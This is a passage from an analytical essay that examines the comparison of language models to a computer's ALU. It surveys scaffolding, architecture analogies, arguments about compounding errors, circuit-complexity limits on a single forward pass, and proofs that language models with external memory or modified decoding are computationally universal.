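Brooker (2025), in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, makes the point about parts and wholes without mentioning ALUs. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, wrote it after a dispute about whether language models can solve large versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. He thinks it matters more whether systems built with language models can solve the puzzle, and says they have been able to for several generations of models.

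His simplest example is counting the letter "r" in a string. Some models get this wrong but can write a line of Python that gets it right every time, so a model with a Python interpreter can do something that the model alone can't. Later, better models could learn to count the letters themselves, but Brooker estimates that this would cost about a million times as much per string, so the example is partly about price.

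Brooker also describes an Amazon product in which a language model extracts rules from a company's documents and factual claims from a chatbot's answer. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then checks that the claims fit the rules. Brooker says the language models of the time couldn't do this kind of reasoning alone. He reports no test of that, and his employer sells the product, but the letter-counting example is enough to support the logical point.

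Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. This suggests an objection to scaffolds full of hand-written tools, which might look like another attempt to build in human knowledge. Brooker replies that access to Python or a solver doesn't build in how people think, and that agents can use these tools to make discoveries of their own. This reply seems right for general-purpose tools, but it is less convincing for a scaffold whose author has written out the steps of a particular job, as we did for the multiplication.

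### A programmer's case for building the rest of the machine

Matt's *The LLM is an ALU* (June 2026) uses the comparison to advise people who build agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. Matt, a programmer who wrote the operating system kernel for an early mobile phone, argues that even a two-dollar CPU has registers, a program counter and a cycle that moves it from one instruction to the next. A language model takes in tokens, returns an output and keeps no record of where it was in a task once the call ends.

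He concludes that waiting for a better model to fix this is a mistake. A larger network or a longer context window would amount to a better ALU, with "fewer arithmetic errors, a wider operand", but no amount of scaling would produce a program counter, which in his view can only belong to the system around the function.

For a single forward pass, Matt is right by definition, because the function $f_\theta$ has no stored state, however large the model is. It is less clear how much this tells us about products. Even a basic chatbot appends each token to the input of the next pass, and a line in the context such as "steps 1 to 3 are done" can record the model's progress through a task. Matt partly accepts this, since he compares the conversation history to an accumulator, a register that collects running results. His claim is easiest to defend if it is about reliability. Ordinary code always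 keeps track of its current step, while a model that has to work out the step from a long conversation will sometimes get it wrong.

Matt's own system used to waste model calls in this way. Its "Remember This" feature, which saved facts from conversations, took four model calls to make one database entry. In the new version, ordinary code handles the sequence of steps, the retries and the record-keeping. It calls the model once, to judge whether a fact belongs with an existing set of instructions and how to merge it in. Matt also stopped listing all the available sets of instructions in the context at the start. The model used to pick one from the list, and its full text stayed in the context for the rest of the conversation. Now, when the model encounters an unfamiliar concept, it calls a search tool that loads the relevant set, much as an operating system loads a page of memory from disk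 only when a program needs it. Matt admits that he has no general method for removing instructions from the context once they are no longer needed.

The system is matbot, Matt's own agent framework, which he presents as the answer to the problem his essay describes. He says the new features are faster, more reliable and much cheaper, but he gives no measurements. As a historical example, he says Intel's 8086 processor was more useful than the earlier 8080 because of what engineers built around the arithmetic. He says multiplication was mostly the same on both, but the 8086 had a multiply instruction and the 8080 didn't. The example still supports him to some extent, because the 8086 carried out that instruction as a built-in series of additions and shifts.

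Matt ends by promising that if you build the rest of the machine, "the ALU you already have will turn out to be enough". He means enough for dependable software, and he doesn't discuss general intelligence. Engineers have known for decades how to make a program counter, so his advice is easy to follow when the problem is sequencing. That doesn't mean anyone knows how to build a part that would let a system learn a new job.

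### Which part of the computer is the language model?

Researchers were using this list of parts before large language models existed. *Amanuensis* (2018), which proposed an AI assistant for programmers, argued that the assistant would need neural equivalents of registers, an ALU and a control unit with a program counter. Since then, people have compared the language model itself to almost every part of the computer.

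*L2MAC* treats the language model as the ALU. The system has a control unit written in ordinary software, a store of files and a list of instructions. The control unit gives the model one instruction at a time, along with a summary of the work so far, and lets it read and rewrite any file. When the context window is nearly full, the control unit has the model save its work and summarise its progress, then restarts it with a fresh context. It also tests the code that the model produces and returns any errors for correction, which the paper compares to the error checks in real processors. Unlike an ALU, the model writes the list of instructions that it then carries out.

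A more common version compares the model to the whole CPU, the context window to working memory, a database outside the model to the disk, and the scaffold to the program. People who use this version disagree about whether the context window is more like main memory, because the model reads its data there, or more like the registers, because it is directly connected to the part that computes. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) gives a precise form of the comparison. A short Python loop takes the next instruction from a table of named strings, fills in any stored values it mentions, and sends it to the model as a prompt. The loop then searches the output for assignments, such as a new value for one of the strings, updates the table, and repeats until the next instruction is "halt". The paper says the model "plays the role of the CPU", which is a little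 generous by the hardware definitions, since the Python code does the fetching and storing.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* extends the comparison to a whole computer system. The model is the CPU, the agent software around it is the operating system, and the standard protocols that connect models to tools are like the sockets and cables that connect a computer to its printer. Of the 188 publications the paper reviews, some treat the model as a CPU and others as the core of an operating system. The paper proposes to settle this by dividing every system into two planes, one in which the model, whose outputs are probabilistic, works out what could be done, and one in which predictable code controls what is allowed. If a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to rewrite a function, ordinary code checks that the file is in a permitted folder, asks the user to approve the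 change first if the rules require it, and keeps a log.

The paper cites an analysis that found that only about 1.6 percent of Claude Code's codebase is logic for AI decisions, while the rest handles matters such as safety controls, tools and context. This is good evidence that a real product needs a lot of software around the model, but a poor measure of how much of the work the model does, because the model's weights aren't in the codebase. The paper is a survey and a proposal, and reports no experiments of its own.

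Mi, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Building LLM Agents by Incorporating Insights from Computer Systems*, treat the model as the control unit and the tools as the logic unit, which is nearly the opposite of the comparison in *L2MAC*. In their example, a user asks for the latest price of the computer he owns. The system finds in its long-term memory that he has a MacBook Pro, the model selects a web search, and the search tool returns a price of $1,599. Brooker's letter-counting example has the same structure, with the Python interpreter as the ALU. Mi and colleagues believed they were the first to compare computer systems with agents based on language models, but *L2MAC* and the paper with the Python loop both appeared in 2023. People have probably arrived at the comparison independently several times, which may be one reason the rebuttal has no clear origin.

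Poggio and Gabrieli Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, look for the parts of a computer inside the model. They compare the attention layers to a memory that finds items by similarity instead of by address. They compare the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector after attention has mixed in information from other tokens, to the CPU. On this view, a transformer with enough time and memory is already a complete programmable computer, and training programs it. If they are right, calling a language model an ALU is misleading. But that wouldn't refute the sufficiency claim, because an ordinary laptop is also a complete computer and is not a general intelligence.

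| Source | The language model is | The memory is | What decides the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L2MAC* | The ALU | Files and a list of instructions | A software control unit, using a list the model wrote |
| Matt | The ALU | Databases outside the model | Mostly ordinary code |
| *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* | The CPU | A table of named strings | An instruction in the table, which the model's output can change |
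| *Model-Native Computing Architecture* | The CPU | The context window and outside stores | The model proposes and code permits |
| Mi and colleagues | The control unit | The context window and databases | The model |
| Poggio and Gabrieli Buchet | The whole computer | The attention layers | The network's own current state |

The rebuttal's logical point holds whether the model is compared to an ALU, a control unit or a CPU, since none of these is a working computer by itself. The choice of comparison matters much more for the dead-end claim, because the core of a system is supposed to determine what the system does next. An ALU does not do this, and in the multiplication the control unit and the program determined every step.

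Taken literally, the ALU comparison describes a system that LeCun could accept, because his own three-layer design already includes a language model and leaves the planning to a world model. Rejecting the dead-end claim requires a comparison like the one Mi and colleagues make, in which the model also decides what to do. Today's coding agents look more like this, because the model usually proposes the next action and the surrounding code carries it out or blocks it. But since no ALU ever served as a control unit, the history of the ALU is no evidence about whether a language model would make a good one for a task that lasts for months.

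## Where the comparison breaks down

### It would defend a pocket calculator too

The rebuttal also applies to a pocket calculator. A calculator alone is not a general intelligence, but it doesn't follow that no system built on one will be. The same is true of a table that lists how often each word follows each other word in a large body of text, which counts as a language model with a context window of one word. Few people would expect connecting this table to a notebook and a web browser to bring it closer to AGI, so the rebuttal gives little reason to expect that doing the same with a large language model would.

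Defenders of the comparison can accept all of this. The rebuttal is an objection to one inference, which is as bad for calculators as it is for language models. We have other reasons to think calculators are hopeless. But anyone who wants to conclude that a language model is a promising core also needs the premise that the model already does the hard part of what a general intelligence does and that the missing parts are easier.

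One way to test this premise is to change the model and keep everything around it the same. Replacing a computer's ALU with a faster one of the same kind produces the same answers sooner, because the method is in the program. If a language model does the hard part, a better model should let the same scaffold succeed at tasks where it used to fail. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested several models on adding up a list of numbers, with every step spelled out, and measured the longest list that each model got right at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps in one go and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. The choice of model mattered, but this is a task that a pocket calculator does better than either model. Support for the premise would require the same pattern across many unrelated tasks, including some that the scaffold's author never planned for.

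LeCun thinks the premise is false. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he described a different design. One network turns the question into an abstract representation, and another scores how well a candidate answer fits it, with zero for a good fit. The system repeatedly adjusts the candidate, still in abstract form, to lower the score. An autoregressive decoder, the component most like today's language models, then turns the result into text, and LeCun said that this decoder "can be very simple". He was describing a blueprint, so it shows what he expects but not whether the design works.

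### Nobody has a parts list

When engineers built the first general-purpose computers in the 1940s, they already had a theory of what such a machine had to do. In 1936 Alan Turing had described an imaginary device with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite list of rules. He proved that a single device of this kind could imitate all the others. An engineer with an ALU could therefore work out that it still needed somewhere to store results and a way for earlier results to determine the next instruction, and could know that nothing else was missing.

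No agreed theory does this for intelligence. LeCun and Hassabis, for example, give different lists of what is missing. The essay *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* lists generalisation and reliability, and reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considered reliability possibly the hardest problem for deep learning. These lists overlap, but some of the items aren't parts that could be added to a machine. Reliability, for instance, describes how the finished machine should behave.

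Researchers have also been wrong before about having the complete list. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. It had two parts, one that searched for possible solutions and one that checked them. In principle this covers any problem with a checkable answer, but the search is usually far too long. For example, a salesman who wants the shortest round trip has 181,440 routes to compare for 10 cities and about 61 million billion for 20.

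A defender can reply that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of them. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines long before thermodynamics explained how they worked. Developers could likewise run a system, see where it fails, and add something to fix the failure. The lack of a theory is also a problem for critics, because without an agreed list of what intelligence requires, it is hard to show that a language model can't be given one of those requirements. LeCun has a candidate theory, but says the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs".

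The objection does take away the reassurance in the ALU's history. In *Epicycles All The Way Down*, Krishnan compares the parts that developers keep adding to language models with epicycles, the small circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits to make their predictions fit. In his view, these parts improve a model's performance but leave its core unchanged. Epicycles predicted the planets' positions fairly well for centuries, so we can't tell from good performance alone which comparison is right. The range of problems each addition fixes would be better evidence. A new kind of memory that improved a system at accounting, nursing and chess without further work would look like a missing part, while separate patches for each job would look more like epicycles.

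### A processor without an ALU

A processor doesn't strictly need an ALU, so comparing a language model to an ALU doesn't imply that a general intelligence will need a language model. People who make the comparison sometimes suggest that it will. *Process vs. Product* quotes a speaker who says large multimodal models are "definitely necessary" for AGI, though perhaps not sufficient.

Hewlett-Packard's Nanoprocessor, designed in 1974, could not add or subtract. It had 16 registers, a program counter, a comparator and a simple "control logic unit" that could increase or decrease a number by one, shift its digits, and set or test single bits (Shirriff, 2020, *Inside the HP Nanoprocessor*). The company used it in voltmeters, spectrum analysers and disk drives. In one clock module, it parsed 24 commands and set the time by simulating button presses on a digital watch chip. It ran at 4 MHz and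 had a projected cost of $15, while Motorola's 6800 ran at 1 MHz and cost $360 at the time.

The Nanoprocessor could still add with a suitable program. Shirriff found a loop in the clock's code that subtracts one from the first number and adds one to the second until the first reaches zero. To add 3 and 5, it goes from (3, 5) to (2, 6), (1, 7) and (0, 8). This is slow, since adding 200 takes 200 rounds. The ALU, supposedly the central part of a computer, was an optional addition. A designer who needed faster arithmetic could connect an external one, as Hewlett-Packard did in one voltmeter with two 74181 chips. The CPU Shack's *The Forgotten Ones* gives the projected price with an ALU as $22, which is $7 more than without one.

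Designers have also replaced the adding circuit in other ways. IBM's 1620, a computer from 1959, looked up sums in a table stored in memory.

Some part of each of these machines still had to turn numbers into other numbers, so one could call the control logic unit a very poor ALU. The function is then essential, but it doesn't follow that any particular part is. By analogy, a general intelligence may need something that understands instructions and proposes what to do, but that might not be a language model. The rebuttal still holds, because the dead-end claim is false if even one route to AGI goes through language models, whether or not they are essential.

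### An ALU has a specification

The maker of an ALU can say exactly what it does. The 74181 has 32 operations on pairs of four-bit numbers, which makes 32 × 16 × 16 = 8,192 cases, or twice as many with the carry input, and an engineer could check them all. Nobody can list the correct outputs for "summarise this contract" in the same way. Many different summaries would be acceptable, and the same model may produce a different one each time.

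An ALU has limits too, but it signals when it reaches them. If a four-bit ALU adds 13 and 5, it outputs 2 and a carry, and the rest of the machine can use the carry to recover the right answer. Language models often fail without a signal. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) tested more than a hundred model variants by having them count the items in lists like "a, a, a" and lengthening the lists until the answers became unreliable. Models typically counted accurately up to some length, far below the longest input they could accept, and then suddenly began to guess. The guesses were often round numbers such as 500 or 1,000 and could be far from the correct count. Reasoning versions used several times as many tokens, with little or no improvement.

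A Python interpreter would avoid this weakness, as in Brooker's letter-counting example. But something has to decide when to use Python, and that decision is harder when the model's wrong answers look just like its right ones.

The network may contain a usable signal. Dai and Fan examined the open-weights model Gemma 3 and found a pattern in its internal activity that tracked the count. The pattern broke down where the answers did, with the first wrong answer at 27 items. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) cites earlier studies that used a model's internal states to detect wrong text in its context, including text the model itself had written. A scaffold might be able to use such a signal as a computer uses the carry, which would make the model easier to build around, though still not exact.

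### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

Unreliable steps matter more in longer tasks. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task, then the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. With 99 percent success per step, this gives

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

for 100 steps, and about 0.00004 for 1,000.

LeCun applies this reasoning to tokens. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones, so the chance of staying inside that set shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. This assumes that errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption". Others have been less cautious, and Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that people have used the argument to predict a hard ceiling on what autoregressive systems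 can do.

Even with all its assumptions, the formula doesn't give a ceiling. Sinha and colleagues turn it around to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If a model gets each step right with independent probability $p$, it has a 50 percent chance of completing about 69 steps without an error when $p$ is 0.99, and about 693 when $p$ is 0.999. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long, so a small gain on short tests can mean a large gain on long ones. A fixed error rate would limit the length of task one model could feasibly complete, but a later model with a lower error rate could complete longer tasks.

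#### Noticing and correcting mistakes

The argument also assumes that a model can't recover from an error in its answer. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) says explicitly that an early error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself". A model can't delete tokens it has written, but it can write "that's wrong, the total should be 143" and continue from there. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves results about long outputs on the assumption that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption suits a legal document in which every clause has to be right, but not a chain of thought whose reader only wants the final answer.

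A small model shows how much depends on this. Suppose each step has a chance $e$ of taking a correct line of work off track, and a chance $r$ of putting a derailed one back. In the long run the work is on track a fraction

$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

of the time. If $e$ is 1 percent and $r$ is 20 percent, this is about 95 percent, however long the task. If $r$ is zero, it is zero, and we are back with LeCun's exponential. So his conclusion depends heavily on whether mistakes can be undone. An agent that has misread a spreadsheet can read it again, but one that has deleted the only copy can't.

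Language models are not very good at noticing their own mistakes. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably fix an error when someone else appears to have made it, but miss the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3 percent. This suggests that the models could often have corrected the error, but something in the way they were continuing the text prevented it.

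#### Errors that come in clusters

Real errors are not independent, which can make results worse as well as better. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number attached, and asked for a running total as new words arrived. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first word. But without a chain of thought, the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50 percent chance of a flawless run after 15 turns.

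To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The more wrong answers there were, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for errors of this kind, in which the failure rate at step $t$ is

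$$q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1},$$

where $\bar q$ is the failure rate with a clean record and $c$ is the effect of earlier errors. With $\bar q$ at 1 percent and $c$ at 0.02, the failure rate reaches about 7 percent by step 100. These values are only for illustration, and the paper doesn't fit the formula to data.

This is worse than LeCun assumed, but the same experiments showed ways to avoid it. Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing old turns from the context, which a scaffold can easily do, also helped models without this training. The researchers warn that their task is artificial and leaves out many of the ways real work can go wrong.

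Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that nearly all serious errors happen at "key" tokens, the ones that depend heavily on distant context. They cite a finding that only about 9 percent of the tokens in ordinary text are of this kind. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with a 1 percent error rate, and the rest are safe, the chance of a correct answer is about 40 percent, compared with 0.004 percent if all 1,000 tokens had that error rate. But if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the answer's length, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially, only more slowly. They think the number grows more slowly than that, but they made no new measurements, so this remains a conjecture.

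#### Voting

A scaffold can also run each step several times and take the majority answer. If three tries are independent and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p),$$

which is 0.9997 when $p$ is 0.99. Over 100 steps that gives about 97 percent instead of 37, for three times the price. Nine tries per step would give almost 99 percent over a million steps.

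*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into the smallest possible steps, gave each step to several copies of a model, and let the copies vote. It also used warning signs to flag suspect answers, to reduce errors that several copies shared. The system completed more than a million steps without a mistake. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that errors must doom any long autoregressive process, although each call to the model was short.

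Voting works much less well when the copies make the same mistakes. If every copy gives the same wrong answer at one step in 500, no number of votes can raise the chance of completing 100 steps correctly above 82 percent. Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from majority voting on their task, as one would expect if many errors were shared. The Towers of Hanoi is also an unusually favorable case. The puzzle has a known method, divides neatly into tiny steps, and has one right answer at each step, none of which is true of running a company.

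LeCun's recent case relies less on compounding errors. In LeCun and Manyika, he repeats his complaints about prediction and planning, and adds that developers can't train a model on every question people might ask. He also says a "pure LLM" does no search. If a system generates many candidates and a second network picks the best, he considers that a primitive form of search and the system no longer a pure language model. By that standard, the million-step system isn't a pure language model either. Compounding errors may therefore be a reason to doubt that a language model is enough by itself, but they are a poor reason to think that nobody can build on one.

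### The version that survives

The best form of the rebuttal, which doesn't mention ALUs, is that a weakness in the model is not automatically a weakness in the system built around it. Anyone who claims that language models are a dead end therefore has to name an ability that general intelligence requires and explain why developers can't add it while keeping a language model at the core.

This version doesn't require language models to be exact, essential, or the last part anyone needs to invent. It also reasonably puts the burden of proof on those who claim that no system of this kind can ever work, because that is a very strong claim. LeCun has taken on part of that burden by arguing that planning needs a search through abstract representations, and the rebuttal doesn't address that argument.

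It also does not make AGI from language models likely. Those who think it is likely still need to show that the model already handles most of the hard parts of tasks that nobody has broken into small steps for it. Only evidence of that kind would distinguish the language model from a pocket calculator.

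## What a language model can compute when it reads its own output

A language model keeps state when it generates text, because each forward pass reads what earlier passes wrote. Critics often say that a model can't carry out a procedure step by step, because it is a stateless function and can't keep track of where it is in a calculation. Matt had this in mind when he wrote that no amount of scaling would give a model a program counter. A single forward pass is indeed stateless, and theorists can say fairly exactly what follows from that.

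### What fits into one forward pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer needs the results of the one before it. A longer prompt gives every layer more vectors to process, but each layer processes them in parallel, so the number of sequential steps in one pass through the model stays the same. If a calculation seems to need more sequential steps than that, the model can complete it in one pass only by using a shortcut.

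*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) turned this into a theorem about circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates like those in an ALU. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC$^0$ is the class of problems that circuits with threshold gates can solve when the depth stays constant as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows at most polynomially, for example as the square or cube of the input's length. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. The paper proves that these constant-depth circuits can simulate any transformer whose internal numbers have a realistic, limited precision, so one forward pass can't solve any problem outside TC$^0$. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) proves the same limit for precision far beyond anything practical, so rounding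 doesn't seem to be the cause.

Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that a transformer should be unable to solve in a single pass, including solving systems of linear equations exactly, deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, and a formal version of planning. The results for linear equations and satisfiability depend on conjectures that most specialists believe but nobody has proved, while the result for planning doesn't. Satisfiability and planning aren't a particular weakness of language models, since no known algorithm solves every large case of either problem in a reasonable time on any kind of machine. The results are also asymptotic, meaning that they apply only once the input is long enough and don't stop a transformer from solving small cases.

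The limit comes from the transformer's main practical advantage, which is that the work in each layer happens in parallel. This lets developers train transformers at enormous scale, but it also keeps the computation shallow. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel design would have similar limits. If so, the limit is no reason to prefer LeCun's world models to language models, since a world model made of transformer layers would be just as shallow in a single pass.

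### Shuffling five objects

Suppose five objects are in the order ABCDE. Swapping the objects in positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE. Swapping positions 2 and 5 then gives BECDA, and swapping 3 and 5 gives BEADC. A person can follow this easily by doing one swap at a time, but a language model limited to a single forward pass has to go straight from the list of swaps to the final order.

Theorists believe this is hard for long lists because a series of swaps can compute logical operations. Suppose switch $x$ swaps positions 1 and 2 when it is on, switch $y$ swaps positions 2 and 3 when it is on, and we apply them in the order $x$, $y$, $x$, $y$. If only one switch is on, its swap happens twice and cancels out. If both are on, ABC becomes BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. The final order differs from ABC only when both switches are on, so the four steps work as an AND gate.

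To evaluate a larger formula, we use the result of one gate as a move in the next. With three or four objects, this stops working after a few levels because the moves cancel out however the switches are set. The computer scientist David Barrington proved in the 1980s that with five objects it works at any depth. So anyone who could always predict the final order of five objects could evaluate any logical formula by translating it into a list of moves. Most theorists believe that TC$^0$ circuits can't evaluate every formula. If they are right, no transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass.

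Tracking four objects is easier because the problem splits into a chain of simpler ones, such as finding whether the number of swaps so far is odd. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that a network can solve such a chain by stacking one block of layers per link. The total depth doesn't depend on the number of swaps.

Even with five objects, though, one pass can track a long series of swaps. The first two swaps in the example combine into a single shuffle, which moves the second object to first place, the fifth to second and the first to last. We can work this out without knowing which objects are where. While one part of a layer combines swaps 1 and 2, another part can combine swaps 3 and 4, and the next layer can combine the two results. Each layer doubles the number of swaps covered, so $L$ layers can cover $2^L$ swaps, or 1,024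 with 10 layers and over a million with 20.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) tested whether real transformers learn to do this. The researchers trained models to work out the order of objects after a sequence of shuffles, then used probes, small classifiers that try to read the current order from the vectors at each layer. If a model combines shuffles this way, a probe at each layer should be able to read the order after twice as many shuffles as a probe at the layer before. For a sequence of 64 shuffles, a probe should read the order after the first 8 at layer 3, the first 32 at layer 5 and all 64 at layer 6.

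The models consistently learned one of two methods. One closely resembled this doubling. The other first computed whether the shuffles so far amount to an odd or an even number of swaps (their parity), which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders. It then chose among the remaining 60 by a similar process of combination. Models that learned the first method tended to generalise better.

This makes the theorem less alarming. A large model with several dozen layers could in theory handle more swaps than any context window could hold. In practice, what a model has learned probably limits it much sooner. For example, counting is well within TC$^0$, but the models in Dai and Fan's tests still lost count.

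### Writing the steps down

The limit on depth disappears when the model can write down the order after each swap. To continue from BECDA, the next pass only has to read that order and apply one more swap. Five objects have 120 possible orders and there are 10 possible swaps, so a network of fixed depth only has to handle 1,200 cases, however long the list of swaps is. The written order serves as a register, and if the model numbers its lines, the line number serves as a program counter.

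Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly exclude this case from their theorem, because a model that conditions on its own output "would violate our formal setup". Their 2024 sequel, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proves that if a transformer can write a number of intermediate steps that grows polynomially with the length of the input, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include the linear equations from the earlier list, but probably not the satisfiability problem.

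A language model gains extra depth by sending results back to its first layer. A network with 80 layers does at most 80 layers of sequential work in one pass, but over 1,000 tokens the longest chain can be 80,000 layers. Only the chosen token carries a result from the top layer back to the first. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is less than 17 bits per pass. The order of five objects takes only 7 bits, so it would fit in one token, but a more complicated state needs many tokens.

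Chain of thought also loses some of the speed of parallel computation. A thousand swaps take at least a thousand passes, one after another, whereas the doubling method would take one. Every line also has to be right, or the model has to detect the mistake later.

The function $f_\theta$ itself has no state, so a critic could reply that the state belongs to the loop and not to the model. But the loop contains no information about swaps or anything else in the task, and every chatbot has such a loop.

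### Two proofs of universality

A system is computationally universal if it can carry out any algorithm, given enough time and memory. A universal Turing machine can do this, and so can anything that can imitate one. Two papers prove that existing language models can imitate a universal Turing machine with their weights unchanged, although both proofs needed an unusual setup around the model.

#### With an outside memory

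In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Dale Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a Python loop and a table of named strings. The system imitated a universal Turing machine with 15 internal states and two tape symbols. If this machine is in state A and reads a 0, it writes a 0, moves right and switches to state B. If it reads a 1, it writes a 1, moves right and stays in state A.

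Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state. The prompt for state A contains the result for a 0, an "if" clause that replaces this result when the symbol is a 1, and an instruction to give the final result. The loop fills in the symbol under the head and stores the model's answer. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so there were 29 prompts to check. With the temperature at zero, the model got all 29 right. These are the only prompts it will ever receive, so the correct answers complete the proof.

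At each step the model only has to evaluate one short "if" statement, but even this was difficult in 2023. Schuurmans couldn't get reliable answers when he added an "else" clause, and some other models failed altogether.

The Python code is limited to simple pattern matching and bookkeeping so that it couldn't be universal by itself. The model couldn't be either, because a deterministic model with a limited context is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. No finite automaton can check whether the brackets match in strings of every length, for example. A laptop also has limited memory, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton too. Computer scientists call it universal because they assume that someone could keep adding memory, and the proof relies on the same assumption about the table.

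#### Without the table

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used neither the table nor the pattern matching. They changed how Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 generates text. Normally a model adds each token directly after the text it has read, and text that drops out of the context window is lost. In what they call extended autoregressive decoding, the window starts at the beginning of a long sequence and moves along it one symbol at a time, while the output goes to the far end. The sequence works like a queue, so the model eventually reads its own earlier output. The logician Hao Wang had studied such queues in 1963 under the name "Lag systems" and had shown that they are universal.

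To imitate a Turing machine, the system has to move the head. In the table below, the letters are symbols on the tape, and the capital marks the position of the head. Each pass reads the first two symbols, adds a copy of the first to the end, and then removes the original. The copy is a capital if the second symbol was a capital, and lower case otherwise.

| Pass | Sequence | Symbols read | Symbol added |
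|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b C d | a b | a |
| 2 | b C d a | b C | B |
| 3 | C d a B | C d | c |
| Result | d a B c | – | – |

After three passes the head has moved from c to b, one place to the left. Moving it to the right is much harder, because each rule can change a symbol only in response to its neighbour on the right. A signal can therefore travel only leftwards, and has to go all the way round the queue to reach the symbol next door. The construction does this with several markers that circulate at different speeds, which the paper compares to the hands of a clock. For a tape of $n$ symbols, one step of the Turing machine takes $2n$ passes if the head moves left and normally

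$$n(n-1)^2 + 3n$$

if it moves right. With 1,000 symbols, that is 2,000 passes for a step to the left and about a billion for a step to the right.

The full system has 2,027 rules and 262 symbols, and the researchers encoded each symbol as a pair of tokens. They put the whole list of rules in the prompt, followed by the two symbols to look up, and checked that Gemini gave the right output for all 2,027 cases. An ALU allows the same kind of exhaustive check.

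The proof assumes that the sequence can grow without limit and that Gemini always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Something must also store the queue, move the window and put the list of rules at the start of every prompt. Schuurmans and colleagues count all this as part of decoding, so they describe the model as "unaided", but the queue could equally be called an outside memory with a very simple controller. They admit that the method might seem peculiar, because Gemini was trained to predict the token right after the window, not one that may be thousands of places later. The proof shows that the model needs very little help, but it doesn't describe how chatbots normally produce text.

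### A computer built into a transformer's weights

Both proofs use a trained model without changing it and put the program in its prompt. In March 2026, the AI company Percepta instead put a computer in the weights. Its post *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a small transformer that runs C programs by generating tokens. A compiler first translates the program into WebAssembly, a set of simple instructions that web browsers can run, and the transformer's weights contain an interpreter for those instructions.

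When the model adds 3 and 5, its input contains instructions to load 3, load 5, add them and output the result. The model writes 3, 5 and 8 in turn, following each with a few tokens that record changes to the machine's state. It then outputs the 8 and halts. Each instruction takes at most five tokens. The model does the addition itself instead of calling an outside program, as a chatbot does when it uses a Python interpreter.

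A transformer can't overwrite old tokens, so the model has to find the current contents of memory by looking back through its output. Attention does this by giving each earlier token a score and retrieving the value attached to the highest one. Suppose the model needs the value stored at address $i$. An earlier token that stored something at address $j$ has the key $(2j, -j^2)$, and the model's query is $(i, 1)$. The score is their dot product:

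$$2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2.$$

This score is highest when $j = i$. If the model looks up address 3, the scores for addresses 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 9 and 8. Attention can also add up values recorded across tokens. Each token records how far to move in the program, and the sum of these moves gives the position of the current instruction. This sum serves as a program counter, although no single place in the network stores it.

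Each of these keys has only two numbers, which also allows a faster search. An ordinary transformer compares each query with every earlier token, so the work per token grows as the output gets longer. Tzamos treats the keys as points in a plane and uses a geometric method to find the best match in time proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens. He reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, and millions of correct steps in one run. The model also solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

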